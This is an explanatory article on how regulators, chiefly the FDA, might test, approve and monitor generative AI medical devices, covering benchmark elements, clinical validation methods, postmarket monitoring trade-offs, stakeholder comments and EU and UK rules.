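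Benchmarking means running many tests without patients, on the finished product rather than the foundation model alone. The paper lists ten elements, and the maker would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The tests in the right-hand column are invented.

| Element | A possible test with the invented patient |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Does the program tell her that a sodium of 121 needs urgent care? |
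| Staying within its scope | If it should only suggest causes, does it decline to set a new dose when she pleads for one? |
| Calibration and deferral | Does it admit that it can't tell a drug reaction from an infection? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know that some diuretics commonly lower sodium? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask what the tablet is and where she went? |
| Handling numbers | Does it query a sodium of 1210? |
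| Communication | Does she understand how soon she needs to act? |
| Robustness | Does it give the same answer for "water pill", and on a second run? |
| Performance in subgroups | Does it do as well for someone who writes in a dialect? |
| Acting through other software | Does it check with a clinician before cancelling her prescription? |

According to Innolitics, the robustness element covers repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. These tests deal well with new wording and format, but they may not include a new combination of findings or a photo of somebody else's rash. A maker could therefore report good robustness without having tested either.

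The FDA wants device makers to set their evaluation methods and passing scores in advance, and to use judges who are independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer. A language model may act as a judge if it meets the same standard of independence. The paper also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data or become so easy that they no longer separate good devices from better ones.

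### From benchmarks to patients

Clinical confirmation would follow by one of five methods, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. The maker runs the device on records of past patients.
2. The device processes current cases in the background, and nobody uses its answers. This is called shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
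4. Clinicians judge the device's answers to real cases.
5. The maker runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The riskier a function, the further down the list its maker would probably have to go.

Each method tests the device on a different sample of unseen inputs. Past records contain real combinations of findings, but only from tests that someone chose to order. Shadow deployment runs the device on current, unedited cases, so it is a good way to find unexpected inputs. But nobody sees the device's replies, so a chatbot can't get answers to its questions. The method therefore suits a program that reads notes better than one that interviews patients. Actors can answer questions, but they work from invented cases. Only a prospective study shows what people do with the advice, and in the Oxford trial much of the benefit was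 lost at that step.

Open-ended answers also need a benchmark. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports doubts about the comparison with an average clinician.

The two standards could lead to different decisions. A panel is likely to set a higher bar, because its members can correct one another. A median clinician more fairly represents the care most patients would otherwise get, though some would get no care at all. Comparing averages under either standard would not show that a device does well on common problems but badly on an unusual combination.

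### How far the comparison with doctors holds

The FDA's analogy to medical licensing is appealing because doctors can be licensed without a list of every possible patient. A licensing exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but it is useful because people who do well on it can usually handle related tasks that it leaves out. People learn medicine in roughly the same order, and their abilities tend to be correlated.

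In the simplest model, an examiner predicts performance in practice from an exam score like this:

$$\hat{z}_{\text{practice}} = r \, z_{\text{exam}}$$

Both $z$ values are in standard deviations above the average, and $r$ is the correlation between exam scores and practice. A candidate who scored 2 standard deviations above average in the exam should be about 1.2 above average in practice if $r$ were 0.6, but only 0.2 above if it were 0.1. Researchers can't assume that an $r$ measured in doctors also holds for programs. To find it for programs, they would need exam scores and clinical results for many different programs, and there have been few clinical studies.

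A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, but it can have gaps where nobody would look for them in a person. Llama 2 Chat recognised barely a quarter of low laboratory results, even with the normal range beside them. Licensing exams don't need to test whether doctors know that 121 is less than 135. The seven models that Shen and colleagues tested did about equally well on ordinary cases but diverged on altered ones, so their scores on ordinary cases were a poor guide to which models would cope with the alterations.

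The FDA's design partly allows for inputs that cannot be listed. It assesses ten elements of competence separately instead of relying on one score, and it adds clinical confirmation. But the assessment of each element still uses a sample of tests to predict performance on inputs outside that sample. This prediction is most reliable when the sample comes from the patients who will use the device.

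Copies of one program are also more likely than different doctors to make the same mistake. Suppose a doctor and a program each get 10% of diagnoses wrong. If two doctors err independently, both will be wrong about only 1% of patients, so a second opinion helps a great deal. If the program always makes the same mistake with the same patient, asking it again leaves the figure at 10%, even at a different hospital. Doctors' errors aren't fully independent, because hard cases are hard for most of them. But doctors still vary more than copies of one program, so a regulator might reasonably demand fewer errors from the program.

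The comparison can also be unfair to programs. A tester can give a program the same patient 300 times, or 40 versions of a message, overnight, which nobody could do with a doctor. An assessment that copied medical exams too closely would miss the chance to run these tests.

### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The paper's most consequential proposal, which the FDA's device centre is considering, is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative device in return for more monitoring once it is in use.

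Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes the main forms of monitoring, in which the maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for drift in the inputs and outputs. The FDA also asks whether supervising software could do some of this monitoring. Pre-release results would become the baseline, and the maker could rerun the same benchmarks whenever the model changed. The maker could organise this through a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves certain kinds of update in advance.

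Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before release examines one version with one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody could have predicted. The firm is paid to take medical software through FDA review, and it says openly that the change would save makers money. Its argument is still good for open inputs, because the actual messages only arrive once people use the device. Lenz notes that the device centre has been reluctant to make such trades in the past.

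However, monitoring can be slow to find a rare failure. Suppose a program answers 100,000 messages a week and gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000, which is 10 a week. If clinicians review 500 random answers a week, they should expect to find a dangerous one about every 20 weeks, by which time patients will have received about 200.

Reviewers would find more dangerous answers if an automatic check helped choose which conversations they read. If the check flagged 5,000 of the weekly messages, including 6 of the 10 dangerous ones, reviewers who read 500 flagged conversations a week would see a dangerous answer about every 12 days. They would never see the 4 that the check misses, so some of the reviews should stay random. Reviewers must also recognise an error from the conversation alone, often without knowing the patient's eventual diagnosis.

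The advisory committee's 2024 suggestions could reduce the number of people at risk. Its members discussed a phase of limited use before wide release, automated audits, and shared systems for hospitals to report errors to the maker and to one another. They also recommended comparing local data with the training data to detect drift. The maker of a device built on a foundation model may not have the training data, so local data would have to be compared with the maker's own test cases instead.

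Drift can also begin when a supplier updates the foundation model. The 2026 paper therefore suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer could give the FDA information such as where the training data came from, how the model is known to fail in healthcare, and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

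### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave conflicting advice. Several of the disagreements go back to the 2024 meeting. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market.

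Industry groups want regulators to avoid new burdens. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but says they give makers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device on either. The Chamber fears that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could greatly increase the requirements, leading companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also objects to treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed has separately opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring AI devices and prefers existing quality rules.

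The Chamber would also test specific tasks instead of general "competency". Its examples include gathering information, choosing treatments and recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. These overlap heavily with the FDA's ten elements, so the two approaches may differ less in practice than in wording. Like a list of inputs, a list of tasks can leave out something a patient asks for.

**Regulators could restrict the inputs.** In 2024 the FDA noted that controls on the types of input and output could allow makers to keep using established, quantitative tests. Innolitics has likewise advised makers to constrain both, so that nobody can turn an authorised device into a general chatbot. Such limits would make the evidence much more convincing, but if strict enough they would exclude details such as the water tablet. They could also push patients towards general chatbots, which accept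 any message and whose makers usually say that they are not for diagnosis.

One option is a separate legal category for software whose uses cannot be confined, so that the FDA would not have to force general programs into classes meant for narrow-purpose ones. The rules for that category could require monitoring from the start. *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Bressman and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* for a pathway modelled on the licensing of doctors, which would include rigorous training before release.

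A new category would probably need a new law, and makers would argue over which products belong in it. The word "licence" is also a problem in the United States, where the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In its response to the discussion paper, the AMA asked for risk-based oversight.

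Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be held responsible for the safety of these devices because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This differs from the committee's approach of shared responsibility. Developer responsibility suits open inputs quite well, since a doctor who sees one conversation can't know how the program handled a thousand similar ones. But a hospital controls which records reach the program and in what order, and only the hospital can fix a fault there.

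A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends to use the responses to inform future guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) also reports that the agency plans to develop a policy. Until it does, generative devices go through the same routes as any other device.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product before it is sold. A program that might miss a dangerous infection could therefore face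 strict requirements whether its input was a form or free text.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules, which classify AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that must be assessed by a notified body. The maker must then manage risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. This requirement suits devices with open inputs, because a maker can easily foresee that patients will ask a symptom checker about treatment.

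The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI medical devices from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the Act that applies these rules to them directly.

Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, whereas the FDA's proposed file would be voluntary. The European requirement covers a model's capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't give device makers access to the training data.

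Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002, and Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Much medical software falls into the lowest British class, in which makers declare their own products compliant. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has planned to move some of this software into higher classes. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators test AI devices together. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 US and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative products and described the work as ongoing.

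### Generative devices already on the market

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most are not generative. The agency does not appear to have authorised a generative device that produces a differential diagnosis from whatever a patient or doctor enters.

The closest example is a narrower device, an UpDoc function that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, which the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025. According to Innolitics, the patient can speak freely, but fixed rules determine the medical decision. The language model can still misinterpret an unfamiliar phrase and pass the wrong value to those rules. UpDoc obtained clearance through the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with an older device, so a generative component doesn't always rule out that route.

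Prof. Valmed, a German tool for health professionals, uses a language model to answer questions about diagnosis and treatment from a collection of validated medical documents. Its maker announced in 2025 that the tool had been certified in the European Union as a class IIb medical device. Only professionals can use it, and its sources are limited to the validated documents, but users can still type questions that nobody tested.

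No generative diagnostic device appears to have a British approval of its own. This is harder to confirm than in the United States, because no single agency in Britain authorises every device. Manufacturers certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, and Great Britain also accepts many products with European certificates. The MHRA registers devices before sale, but registration doesn't mean the agency has tested them.
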